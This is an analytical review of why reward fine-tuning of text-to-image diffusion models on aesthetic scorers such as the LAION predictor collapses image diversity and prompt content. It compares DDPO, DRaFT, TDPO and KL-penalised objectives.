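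The reference probabilities appear there only as logarithms, so a picture's rarity does surprisingly little to stop the model from favouring it. If the texture were one picture in a billion instead of one in ten thousand, it would still overtake the painting at α = 0.11. A model that always drew the same picture, with reference probability q, would incur a penalty of α · log(1/q). For the original texture, the penalty is 9.2α, which is 2.3 points of reward at α = 0.25. That is less than the texture's three-point reward advantage over the photo.

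The example makes the collapse look too sudden because it includes only proper paintings and pure textures. In Kang and colleagues' DRaFT run, the animals dissolved over several checkpoints. If the example also included half-dissolved wolves that scored 7, the content would fade more gradually. The example also assumes that the texture scores highest.

### Is collapse inevitable?

Clark and colleagues blamed the convergence of their pictures on deficiencies in the reward. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) disagree. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, they hold that maximising any expected reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and they offer a proof.

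The proof looks for the distribution p that maximises ∫ p(x) r(x) dx, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition turns the quantity to maximise into

∫ p(x) [ r(x) − λ ] dx + λ

Wherever r(x) is below λ, any probability lowers the total, so the best amount is zero. If r(x) were above λ anywhere, adding probability there would always raise the total, and the probabilities could not sum to one. So λ must equal the highest reward, and all the probability sits where the reward reaches that value. If only one image has the highest reward, the result is a Dirac delta, a distribution with all its probability at one point. Given a prompt, the same steps lead to a delta at the highest-reward image for that prompt.

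Jena and colleagues assume that the model can represent any distribution, that nothing penalises it for moving away from the reference model, and that the reward is not flat at its peak. Their result doesn't depend on the training algorithm or on what the reward measures, so it would also hold if the reward measured file size instead of beauty.

That generality is also a reason to read the conclusion narrowly. By reward hacking, Jena and colleagues mean "the model only producing a very small subset of samples". The proof doesn't require a gap between the reward and what people want, since a flawless judge of single pictures would lead to the same delta. It shows that diversity collapse is inevitable under its assumptions. Jena and colleagues are right about that, and no improvement in how a judge scores single pictures would help. But the loss of the prompt under an aesthetic score does come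 from a deficiency in the reward, which doesn't take the prompt as an input.

The proof also explains why dropout, which randomly disables the predictor's units, did not help Clark and colleagues. Jena and colleagues observe that dropout only replaces the score with its average over all the random choices. That average is another fixed function of the image with its own peak, so the same reasoning applies.

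Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, start instead from the solution with a KL penalty and let the penalty shrink. They compare each image with the best one, x*:

p*(x|c) / p*(x*|c) = [ p_ref(x|c) / p_ref(x*|c) ] · exp( [ r(x, c) − r(x*, c) ] / α )

For every image other than x*, the exponent is negative and goes to minus infinity as α goes to zero, so all the ratios go to zero and the probability concentrates on x*. This assumes that x* is the only highest-scoring image and that the reference model gives it some probability. If the reference model could never produce x*, the penalised model could not either, however small α became. That exception probably matters little in practice, because each denoising step draws from a Gaussian, which gives every outcome at least a tiny probability.

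Liu and colleagues add that the gradient of the penalised objective is an average over pictures that the current model draws, so the penalty acts only on those. If a kind of picture has shrunk to 0.1% of the output, a batch of 64 has about a 6% chance of containing one, and in most updates nothing specifically favours bringing it back. The penalty still lowers the probability of pictures that the model draws too often, but the probability this frees need not go to the kinds that have disappeared.

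They call diversity collapse a "curse" of this sort of training and say that the objective inevitably leads to it. Their derivation supports a weaker claim, that collapse becomes complete only as α approaches zero. At any fixed α above zero, the solution still gives some probability to everything the reference model can draw. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which deals with models that grade reasoning steps, presents this as a proof that KL penalties prevent mode collapse. If the reference model gives every output some probability, the penalised solution does too. That is true, but the probability can be very small. In the worked example, photos have a probability of only 0.3% at α = 0.2.

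### Does the penalty itself favour few images?

Positive probability is therefore too weak a standard. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a stricter one, that all high-reward outputs should have a high probability, and argue that KL-penalised training fails it by design. They work from the ratio of two outputs in the optimal solution:

log[ p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) ] = log[ p_ref(x₁) / p_ref(x₂) ] + [ r(x₁) − r(x₂) ] / α

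If the reference model gives two outputs equal probability, a small difference in reward can make one far more likely than the other. With α = 0.001, a common setting in language-model training, a difference of 0.1 makes the better output about 10⁴³ times more likely. Image scores use different scales, so α is meaningful only relative to the spread of the scores. At α = 0.05, scoring 0.2 higher, the typical spread among Black and colleagues' wolf pictures, multiplies a picture's odds by 55.

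If two outputs earn the same reward, however, the last term is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model for any α. A high-scoring image that the reference model rarely produces therefore stays rare relative to an equal-scoring one that it produces often.

The 2025 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* says that common settings "tend to specify unimodal target distributions". The abstract of the 2026 conference version instead describes probability concentrating on a single high-reward region. The later wording is safer, because the formula never removes an output that the reference model can produce.

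How damaging the result is depends on the purpose of the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues want good but rare outputs to become common, but the penalty cannot make a rare output more common relative to others with the same score. For someone who only wants to keep the reference model's variety, the same formula is reassuring, provided that α is large compared with the differences in score.

Even when the reward ignores the prompt, the penalised optimum can raise the score without losing any content. Suppose that the embeddings of the reference model's pictures have a Gaussian distribution for each prompt, with a different mean μ for each but the same covariance Σ, and that the reward is a linear function w·z of the embedding z. Multiplying each distribution by exp(w·z/α) and renormalising moves its mean to μ + Σw/α and leaves its covariance unchanged. Every mean moves by the same amount, so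 the pictures stay as varied as before and the prompts stay as far apart. The distributions also never collapse to a delta, because a linear function has no peak.

This case is relevant to the real one because the LAION score is also linear. But CLIP embeddings have a fixed length of one, so the clouds cannot keep moving in a straight line. As an embedding points further in the rewarded direction, the part of it that represents everything else, including the subject, gets shorter. If the embedding's cosine with the rewarded direction rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the length of that remaining part falls from 0.98 to 0.6. This may partly explain why images lose little content when the score first rises and much more later.

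### From the optimum to a real training run

No experiment has trained a model to the optimum, and a real network may be unable to represent it. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their proof, but they saw a substantial loss of diversity even in models fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts how a model can change. That restriction evidently does not prevent the problem. Their rewards, PickScore and HPSv2, both take the prompt as input.

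The optimum also does not determine how fast a model approaches it. In one idealised version of training, each round multiplies the probability of every image by exp(η r(x)), where η is a small step size, and then rescales. After n rounds, the model's distribution is p_ref(x|c) · exp(nη r(x)), rescaled, which is the penalised solution with α = 1/(nη). An unpenalised run would therefore pass through the rows of the table from top to bottom. The texture would rise from 2.4% to 72% of the pictures as the amount of training doubled.

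A different update rule has the same optimum and a very different timetable. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a model with one adjustable number per outcome and follow the plain gradient of the expected reward. The ratio of two outcomes then changes as

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where aᵢ is the amount by which outcome i beats the current average reward. An outcome's probability multiplies its own advantage, so common outcomes get a head start. At the beginning of the worked example the average score is 5.10. The term for paintings is 0.0999 × 0.90, or 0.090, and the term for the texture is 0.0001 × 2.90, or 0.00029. Paintings get a push about 310 times as strong, despite scoring two points less. A run like this could look for a very long time as if it had settled on harmless paintings. An image model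 adjusts weights that all its pictures share, so neither rule describes it exactly, and the time to collapse has to come from experiments.

Ties could also prevent collapse, at least in theory. If several images share the top score, Jena and colleagues' proof allows any mixture of them, and the penalised solution keeps them in their original proportions. The prompt could even still affect the output if the best wolf and the best snake scored exactly the same. This is unlikely to help much with the LAION score, which is a linear function of fixed-length embeddings and so has a single best direction. Any images that reached it would have the same embedding, so CLIP could not distinguish them.

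Where exact ties do exist, training seems to break them. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer with either 1 or 2, which earned the same reward. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer. Most chose 1, which the original model already favoured. The runs that chose 2 did not reach the optimal solution, which never reverses the original model's preference between equally rewarded answers.

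Sinha and colleagues found the same in a grid world with several equally good destinations, where a standard algorithm concentrated most of its probability on one. They attribute this to the feedback in their equation, in which the likelier of two equally good outcomes gets a larger push. But the push weakens as the worse outcomes become rare and the good outcomes' advantage over the average shrinks. With two tied winners and one loser, the ratio of the winners' probabilities eventually grows only as the square root of training time. Sampling noise therefore probably also contributed to the collapse in these experiments. Neither experiment involved images.

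*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compares several methods after each had reached an aesthetic score of about 7. AlignProp, which follows the reward's gradient, produced pictures in one fixed painting style. DDPO produced photographic pictures with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish", so the backgrounds no longer depended on the prompt. The worked example leaves out this kind of partial information loss because its texture is all-or-nothing.

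The two methods had the same reward and reached the same score but converged on different pictures, so at least one of them was not moving directly towards a shared optimum. TDPO, which the paper introduces, reached the same score with both paintings and photographs, and with backgrounds that suited the prompts. If those samples are typical, a score of 7 does not by itself force the pictures to converge. They may not be typical, since Lee and colleagues later measured less variety for TDPO than for DDPO.

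## What makes the collapsed images score so highly?

In Kang and colleagues' runs, the images became abstract textures instead of, say, attractive pictures of wolves. The objective alone can't explain this. The LAION predictor must have scored the textures higher than the animals. The people whose ratings it was trained on may have liked pictures of that sort, or it may give wrong scores to pictures unlike the ones they rated.

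### Whose ratings?

Schuhmann fitted the first version of the predictor to 5,000 rated AI-generated images. The second version, which matches Black and colleagues' description of their reward, draws on three datasets. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces their history through code repositories, documentation and an unlisted video by Schuhmann.

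| Dataset | Images | Mean ratings per image | Kind of image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | 210.1 | Photographs from online contests, 2002–2012 | Members of dpchallenge.com, a photography site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 | 1.2 | AI-generated pictures, 2022 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.48 | Logos from the web | 18 AI enthusiasts |

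The 176,000 ratings that Black and colleagues mention therefore cover only the SAC part of the training data. Most of the training images are photographs. Schuhmann chose the mix by eye and included each dataset once because he liked those results best.

The ratings don't all measure the same thing. Contest voters judged each photograph as an entry on a theme, such as skyscapes, while the other volunteers rated each picture by itself. Photographs in contests on unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to get lower marks. The predictor may therefore give low scores to unpleasant subjects even in good photographs.

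The number of raters per picture matters too. An AVA score averages about 210 votes, and an average of that many rarely comes close to 10. Most SAC pictures have a single rating, which can easily be a 10. AI-generated pictures therefore probably dominate the top of the scale, which would explain why Black and colleagues found mostly artworks there. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the SAC ratings, so few people decided which pictures reached the top. According to the dataset's documentation, their feedback will "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

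### Five layers that work as one

Black and colleagues call the predictor a linear model on top of CLIP embeddings, while Clark and colleagues call it a feedforward neural network, a term that usually implies a nonlinear function. The code shows that both descriptions are correct. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a readable copy in a library of image-quality measures, passes the CLIP embedding through layers of 1,024, 128, 64 and 16 units to produce a single score. Most neural networks have a nonlinear function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here every ReLU is commented out, so the program skips it. The only other operation between the layers is dropout, which normally operates only while the predictor itself is learning, so the layers together compute a linear function when they score an image.

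A chain of linear layers is itself linear, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. With a 768-number embedding as input, the five layers contain 927,969 adjustable numbers, but 769 are enough to describe the function that they compute together:

score = w · e(x) + b

Here e(x) is the CLIP embedding of image x, w is a fixed list of 768 weights, and b is a constant.

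Schuhmann also trained networks with ReLUs. They predicted the ratings slightly better, but he preferred how the linear version ranked the images in LAION-5B. A Hugging Face copy of the weights includes a ReLU version alongside the linear one. Newer projects have kept the linear design. Pref-Restoration's *aesthetic_scorer.py*, from a codebase for reinforcement learning on flow models, has the same five layers and no activation functions.

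### One direction for every picture

The gradient of a linear score with respect to the embedding is w for every picture, so the embeddings of a wolf and a teapot both gain score by moving in the same direction. The pixel changes needed to move them still differ, because the CLIP encoder is not linear.

To see what this does to the differences between pictures, take two embeddings, u and v, of length one and at right angles to each other. Let ŵ be a vector of length one that points in the direction of w, and suppose that it is at right angles to both. Moving each embedding a distance s along ŵ gives u + sŵ and v + sŵ. Their dot product is s², because all the other terms are zero, and each has length √(1 + s²). Their cosine similarity is therefore

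s² / (1 + s²)

This is 0 at the start, 0.5 at s = 1 and 0.9 at s = 3. Neither u nor v has changed, but the part that the two embeddings share has grown until it outweighs what distinguishes them.

CLIP embeddings always have a length of one, so they move on a sphere, which we can picture as a globe with ŵ at the North Pole. The score depends only on latitude, and longitude represents everything else about the picture, including its subject. Two embeddings that start on the equator, 90 degrees of longitude apart, and move due north get closer together all the way. Their cosine similarity reaches 0.5 at 45 degrees north (s = 1) and 0.9 at about 72 degrees north (s = 3).

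The globe also helps to explain how AlignProp and DDPO could reach the same aesthetic score with such different pictures. Images with the same score lie on the same latitude but can be at different longitudes. They have less room to differ near the pole, where the score is highest.

LAION used this shared direction deliberately in a search tool. Its page for its first aesthetic dataset says the tool can add one fixed "aesthetic embedding" to any text query, whether for castles or cats, and rescale the result. The tool makes this shift only once and can return only existing pictures, whereas fine-tuning can repeat the shift thousands of times and create new pictures to match.

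An important limit of the argument is that it concerns points on a sphere, not pictures. The embeddings of possible pictures may occupy only a small part of that sphere, with none near the pole. Even if a picture with an embedding near the pole exists, the image model may be unable to produce it. One could test the argument by computing the embeddings of collapsed pictures from a real run and checking whether they have moved towards ŵ and towards one another, as the geometry predicts. The published weights are enough to convert a score of 8 into a latitude.

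Convergence also does not require a linear score, because the argument from the objective applies to any predictor that ignores the prompt. A linear score makes the route unusually simple, since the same direction raises the score from any starting point.

### What the predictor scores highly

The geometry doesn't determine what a picture near the pole would look like, but Taylor and colleagues' audit gives some idea. They ran the predictor on 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art, and on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art.

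| Images | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| WikiArt, cityscapes | 5.97 | 47% |
| WikiArt, portraits | 5.90 | 40% |
| WikiArt, landscapes | 5.87 | 35% |
| WikiArt, illustrations | 5.36 | 7% |
| WikiArt, abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0% |
| Metropolitan Museum, European paintings | 5.73 | 21% |
| Metropolitan Museum, photographs | 5.40 | 8% |
| Metropolitan Museum, drawings and prints | 5.06 | 0.7% |

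The highest scores go to realistic pictures of a few subjects. Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two French painters of cityscapes, painted less than 0.5% of the images in WikiArt but about one in six of those that score 6.5 or more. Cortès's median score is 7.09, compared with 5.51 for Picasso and 5.17 for Dalí. None of the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman works reached 6.5.

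This partly explains the early change of style in fine-tuned models. These scores would encourage a move from photographs towards realistic paintings, but not towards drawings, since illustrations and drawings score lower than paintings and, in the museum's collection, lower than photographs.

A fault in the scorer probably explains the most striking drawings, the "stylized line drawings" in the first version of Black and colleagues' paper. In seashell123's discussion thread, Kevin Black traced the fault to the chips the team used, which multiplied numbers at a precision low enough to distort the CLIP embeddings. For one test image, the cosine similarity between the correct and distorted embeddings was only 0.8. The faulty scorer gave "the ugliest meme" about the same score as the most beautiful painting. Black could not recreate the drawings by imitating the low-precision arithmetic on other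 hardware, so the explanation is not certain. If it is right, training on a meaningless score produced a consistent style that Black found more eye-catching than the correct results, so an attractive style is weak evidence that a scorer reflects anyone's taste.

### When the raters' taste is enough

Some scorers do reproduce what their raters liked, and that alone can mean the user doesn't get everything the prompt asked for. Faces are the clearest example. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even among the real faces, people tended to rank higher the ones they found attractive. They did so when asked about image quality, and more strongly when asked about aesthetic preference.

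The researchers then edited 100 face photographs, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, and scored the resulting 16,000 images. Attractiveness was the attribute that correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five preference models, including PickScore (0.64) and HPSv2.1 (0.68), a later version of HPSv2. These models had apparently learned a real human preference. The researchers next used HPSv2.1 to steer an image model, PixArt-α, with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". After 20 steps of optimisation, the faces' average attractiveness, estimated by a separate classifier on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen from 0.15 to 0.87. Although HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input, its scores rose as the images moved away from the prompt.

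The LAION predictor served as a control in the scoring experiment, and attractiveness was not among its five strongest correlates. Mannering and colleagues describe it as not trained on human preference data, which is true only in the narrow sense that its raters scored pictures one at a time and did not choose between them. Mannering and colleagues saw no clear pattern in its correlations, but the list seems to lean towards women's faces. The strongest correlation was 0.37, for blond hair, and the other four were for a pointy nose, earrings, arched eyebrows and, negatively, a moustache. Taylor and colleagues found a similar tilt in LAION's own collection, where images with captions that mention women score 6.5 or more unusually often and those with captions that mention men do so unusually rarely.

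The same conflict arises when a user wants a picture that most people would find ugly. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a language model to rewrite 300 image captions so that they requested flaws or moods that people usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. They generated a picture from each original and each rewritten caption, then used several scorers to judge which of the two better fitted the rewritten one. HPSv3, a newer preference model, was correct in 38% of cases, which is worse than guessing. Plain CLIP, which has had no training on preferences, was correct in 91%, so the difficulty of the prompts can't explain the gap.

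Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 photographs from AVA that deliberately use blur, grain, odd exposure or similar effects. They compared each with a clean AI-generated picture of the same content. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15, even though the prompt asked for the effect. Guo and colleagues argue that the scorers work as their developers intended, and that the mistake is treating average taste as a standard for everyone.

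These tests did not include the LAION predictor, but it does not take the prompt as input, so it cannot adjust its score for such requests. If its training ratings penalise blur, fine-tuning will tend to remove blur even when the user wants it.

### Scores beyond the data

The raters' taste explains the abstract textures less well. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings in Taylor and colleagues' audit scored as high as 6, yet images from the fine-tuned models in Kang and colleagues' experiments averaged about 8 as they collapsed into textures. If the predictor had learned from its raters to favour abstract pictures, the paintings should have scored well too. The textures may have kept some features of high-scoring paintings, such as their colours or brushwork, without the scene that usually accompanies them.

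A linear predictor is especially open to this kind of error. If warm light and rich colour went with higher ratings among the training images, the predictor would keep adding points as those qualities increased, even far beyond anything the raters saw. It gives each image a single score, with no sign of whether the image is unfamiliar. A score of 8 is far outside the usual range, as only two of the 249,351 museum images scored 7 or more.

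*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* reports average LAION scores of 6.31 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 6.44 for FLUX.1-dev, both much newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5. The prompts differ from the animal names, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, an old model's half-dissolved animals are unlikely to look far better than the normal output of these two. More likely, scores that high no longer track how good the pictures look.

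Even among ordinary pictures, the predictor is a poor guide to fine differences. Ba and colleagues tested it on pairs of images for which users had already chosen a favourite. It gave the favourite the higher score 50.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. PickScore did so 74.8% of the time, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the users had seen the prompt and the LAION predictor scores the image alone. The LAION predictor reached 77.8% on pairs in which one picture came from a more detailed prompt written by a language model, but there the researchers had assumed that the more detailed picture was better. The predictor can apparently distinguish a plain picture from a polished one, but this is little evidence that it can predict which of two polished pictures people would prefer, and fine-tuning soon makes most pictures polished.

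Clark and colleagues used dropout to test whether the fine-tuned model was exploiting a fragile quirk in a few of the predictor's units. Randomly switching units off should have made such a quirk useless, but the pictures still became alike at a dropout rate of 0.95, which leaves only about three units active at a time in a layer of 64.

Because the predictor is linear, this result is even less surprising than Jena and colleagues' argument about averages implies. Dropout normally scales up the surviving units to make up for the missing ones, so a linear predictor's average score under dropout is exactly its original score. The experiment therefore counts against explanations that depend on a precise pattern in a few units. It leaves open whether w itself is a poor guide to beauty far from the training images. If Clark and colleagues applied dropout only to the layers after the CLIP encoder,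 it also leaves open whether the encoder misrepresents the collapsed pictures.

A second predictor could help separate those possibilities. Thoukydidis and hlky, in *Collaboration Between LAION and the Stable Horde*, describe one that uses a larger CLIP encoder and the same three sets of ratings. If the collapsed images scored poorly on it, a peculiarity of the original encoder would be the likely cause of their high scores. If they scored well on it too, the cause would more probably be the ratings or the way a linear function extends them. To decide between those two, researchers would have to show people the textures and ask the question that LAION's raters answered.

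## What does the training procedure add?

Training runs that use the same scoring model can end very differently, so the scorer cannot fully explain semantic collapse. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (*Do Less, Achieve More*, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION score with the usual animal prompts and compared several methods at an average LAION score of 7. The average ImageReward was 0.97 with DDPO, about the same as Kang and colleagues measured for the untrained model, but −0.47 with TDPO. The base model, prompts, reward and final score were the same, so the gap came from the training procedure or from chance.

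Chance could account for much of the training procedure's apparent effect, since ImageReward varied widely across Lee and colleagues' three DDPO runs. To show that some part of the procedure causes collapse, an experiment should change only that part and compare models at equal aesthetic scores, preferably over several runs. Few of the proposed explanations have been tested this way.

### One number per picture or one per pixel

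DRaFT raises the score much faster than DDPO, mainly because it backpropagates the reward. This gives it the slope of the score with respect to each of the 786,432 pixel values in a 512-by-512 colour picture, while DDPO learns from one number per picture.

DDPO and reward backpropagation also search differently. DDPO raises the probability of high-scoring pictures the model has already drawn, so it can reach an unfamiliar kind of picture only in small stages. Reward backpropagation follows the gradient of the score, which gives a direction of improvement even when none of the model's current pictures lie that way. This suggests that DDPO will lose variety first, as it narrows in on the best of its current pictures, and that reward backpropagation will leave the range of recognisable pictures sooner.

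In the curves from Kang and colleagues, alignment fell sharply for DRaFT and ReFL, and diversity fell early for DDPO, which fits this expectation. But the runs differed in more than the source of the gradient. DRaFT and ReFL were planned to train for up to 2,000 steps and DDPO for up to 500, and DRaFT's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 40 times ReFL's. DDPO also never reached a score of 8, so the comparison doesn't show how much content it would have lost at that score.

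Kang and colleagues' own method, SQDF, is evidence that following the reward's gradient does not by itself destroy the content. SQDF follows the gradient, as DRaFT does, yet on Stable Diffusion XL it ended with a higher aesthetic score than DRaFT (7.86 against 7.18), a higher ImageReward (1.21 against 0.91) and more DreamSim diversity (0.57 against 0.48). SQDF also has a KL penalty, a store of earlier pictures and other additions, so this comparison does not show which of them made the difference.

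### Training through the last step

Kang and colleagues' pictures of animals dissolving into texture come from DRaFT-1, the version of DRaFT that follows the gradient through only the final denoising step. This shortcut may contribute to the collapse, since a gradient through all 50 steps would account for the whole denoising process.

In practice, the full gradient is hard to use. The chain rule multiplies together the effects of successive steps, so if each step enlarged a small change by 10%, 50 steps would enlarge it more than a hundredfold. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients did explode as K, the number of steps they passed through, increased. On HPSv2, where the untrained model scored 0.270, the average after 10,000 training steps depended strongly on K:

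| K | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 score | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.343 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

Performance on the aesthetic score also got worse as K rose above 10. Clark and colleagues tested whether exploding gradients were the cause by varying the limit at which they clipped, or shortened, long gradients. A tight limit helped considerably at K = 50, although it did not close the gap, and the limit made almost no difference at K = 1. Exploding gradients therefore explain at least part of the problem with long chains. Kang and colleagues had a similar problem when they used several sampler steps to predict the finished picture. Two steps worked much better than a one-step formula, but four made training unstable.

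Clark and colleagues also found that the gradient for K = 1 is nearly perpendicular to the gradient for K above 30. This could happen even if DRaFT-1 is training towards the same goal. The gradient for K above 30 is the sum of the one-step gradient, g, and a contribution from the earlier steps, h. If h is at right angles to g and 100 times as long, the angle between g and g + h is 89.4 degrees, yet a small move along g still raises the reward. Exploding gradients would make h very long, so they could produce the near-right angle by themselves.

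Training on the last step still changes the others, because every step uses the same network weights. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this by switching the LoRA weights on for only part of the sampling process. Using the trained weights for just the last few steps barely changed the pictures, and substantial changes required at least 10 to 20 steps. When they instead used the trained weights at the start and the original weights afterwards, they found that the early steps mattered too.

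So DRaFT-1 alters the early steps, where the layout forms, without measuring how this affects the finished picture. This could plausibly damage content by accident. The switching experiment isolates the steps where the learned change acts, but Clark and colleagues used it to study how pictures improve. Running it on a collapsed model would show whether the animal disappears because of changes to the early steps or the late ones.

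The shortcut might also favour texture, since the final step can change little except fine detail. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues trained the model to draw a mouse that an image classifier would label as a cat. The mice mostly kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures. The researchers attribute this to the classifier's heavy reliance on texture, so the result is weak evidence about the training method.

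Images can collapse without this shortcut. Kang and colleagues observed collapse with both SEIKO, which passes the gradient through a randomly chosen number of steps (up to 50), and PPO+KL, which does not use the reward's gradient.

### One set of weights for every prompt

Fine-tuning updates one set of weights shared by all prompts, so a change that makes "wolf" pictures score higher also affects "snake" pictures. Training favours changes that raise scores for many prompts at once.

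Suppose the gradient for each of the 45 animal prompts is the sum of a part common to all of them and a part specific to that animal. Averaging over the prompts leaves the common part unchanged. If the specific parts are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their average is only 1/√45, or about 15%, as long as each one. Updates therefore consist mostly of changes that suit every animal, such as richer light or more detail. A reward that ignores the prompt probably makes the common part even larger.

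This would explain why the effects spread so far beyond the training prompts, as with Black and colleagues' toasters and coffee cups. Clark and colleagues saw a similar spread with HPSv2, where a model trained on the 45 animals applied its new style to quite different subjects. They count this as successful generalisation, which it is for someone who wants that style everywhere.

The same tendency becomes a fault when the prompt asks for something else. Clark and colleagues found that their mixed-reward model added unwanted detail to pictures, which they call over-generalisation. That model was trained on a large and varied set of prompts, so the fault can occur without training on a short list of animals. Only the LAION part of the reward ignored the prompt, and the experiment does not show how much of the extra detail came from that part.

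Sharing weights across prompts probably has more effect on how quickly and widely the damage spreads than on where training would eventually end. Even if each prompt had its own weights, the same picture would still score highest for all of them under an unpenalised aesthetic objective. None of these studies trained separate weights to measure the difference.

### Does equal credit cause over-optimisation?

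In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Ziyi Zhang and colleagues argue that DDPO can lead the model to overfit the final score because it gives every denoising step the same credit. They say this ignores the order in which a picture forms, and so conflicts with the model's "temporal inductive bias", its built-in tendency to work in stages.

Their remedy, TDPO, adds a critic, a small network that looks at an unfinished picture and predicts its final score. The critic uses the reward model's own image encoder, followed by five layers. The credit for a step from the noisy image xₜ is

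r(x₀, c) − V(xₜ, c)

where V is the critic's prediction. If the finished picture scores 7 and the critic expected 6.8, the step gets a credit of 0.2. TDPO also updates the model after each denoising step, which makes 100 updates per round of pictures, compared with two in the standard DDPO code.

But subtracting the prediction changes less than it seems to. In the published formula, the critic sees the image before the step, so its prediction is the same number, b, for every next image that the model might draw. The average contribution of b to the gradient is

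b · Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = b · ∇ Σ p(x) = b · ∇1 = 0

where the sum runs over the possible next images. Apart from the effect of clipping large updates, the critic therefore leaves the average direction of training unchanged and alters only the noise around it. DDPO's equal credit is not an error in the objective either. The reward arrives at the end, after every step has had its chance to influence it, so the final score is a correct but noisy signal for all of them.

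Less noisy updates could still help if, as McAllister and colleagues suggested, noise in the updates allows drift in qualities that the reward does not measure. Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish this explanation from a conflict with the order of denoising.

One of their controls helps isolate a cause. They retrained DDPO with 100 updates per round, and it learned faster but over-optimised more than standard DDPO. The reward and algorithm were the same, so the update schedule itself apparently matters, although they also cut the learning rate to a third, which slightly confounds the comparison. TDPO did better than this faster DDPO at the same number of updates, but the critic was probably not the only difference. TDPO averages each update over many pictures at one denoising step, whereas they describe other methods as updating batch by batch.

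### Do TDPO's images keep more content?

Zhang and colleagues measured over-optimisation by training on one score and plotting another against it, a test they call cross-reward generalisation. They used ImageReward to check models trained on the aesthetic score, PickScore for those trained on HPSv2, and HPSv2 for those trained on PickScore. TDPO did better than DDPO and AlignProp in all three tests, and again on eight animals that were not in the training prompts.

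They also compared pictures from models whose aesthetic scores were all within 0.1 of 7. Four prompts tested more than the presence of an animal:

- "A green colored rabbit" tested colour.
- "Four wolves in the park" tested counting.
- "A cat and a dog" tested composition.
- "A dog on the moon" tested location.

None of the four prompts was used in training, and Zhang and colleagues judged that TDPO's pictures matched them better. These prompts are more demanding than "wolf" or "snake", because a picture can get the colour or number wrong while the animal stays recognisable. However, the researchers generated the pictures from a single random seed and list only one training seed for each method.

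Zhang and colleagues present the cross-reward results as curves, but later papers give numbers for DDPO and TDPO at nearly equal aesthetic scores. One of them, *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), compares methods at a score of about 6. All the results in the table are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Source | Method | LAION score | ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, *Explore or Converge?* | DDPO | 6.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
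| | TDPO | 6.07 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Lee and colleagues | DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| | TDPO | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Yan and colleagues, *Do Less, Achieve More* | DDPO | 7 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| | TDPO | 7 | −0.47 | 0.41 |

TDPO's pictures were less varied than DDPO's in all three comparisons and matched their prompts less well in two. The two papers from 2026 share lead authors and promote rival methods, so they should not count as fully independent. Even so, the claim that TDPO preserves more variety at a given score has not held up. TDPO did reach a score of 7 faster, in 9.5 hours compared with DDPO's 12.3. Frequent updates may explain both this speed and the reduced variety and prompt matching, as they did for Zhang and colleagues' faster version of DDPO.

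### The critic's neurons

Zhang and colleagues also suspected primacy bias, a tendency to overfit to early training data. They looked for it in the critic. They divided each neuron's average absolute output by the average for its layer, and called the neuron dormant if the result was zero and active otherwise. During training, they periodically reset either the dormant neurons or the active ones to random starting weights.

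Resetting the critic's active neurons reduced over-optimisation. Resetting all the neurons made it worse, and resetting only the dormant ones made it worse still. Zhang and colleagues concluded that active neurons carry the primacy bias and that dormant neurons restrain over-optimisation. TDPO-R, the version of TDPO based on this finding, resets the critic's active neurons every 10 rounds.

The variants in these tests differ only in which neurons they reset, so the tests are good evidence that the critic's state affects the outcome, at least in those runs. The explanation based on early experience is much less certain, because none of the tests changed the critic's early training data.

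It is also unclear whether the dormant neurons do anything useful. Zhang and colleagues report that the same neurons stayed dormant throughout training, and take this as a sign of a lasting restraint. A simpler explanation is that the critic's neurons use ReLU, so one that outputs zero for every picture receives no gradient and tends to stay at zero whether or not that helps.

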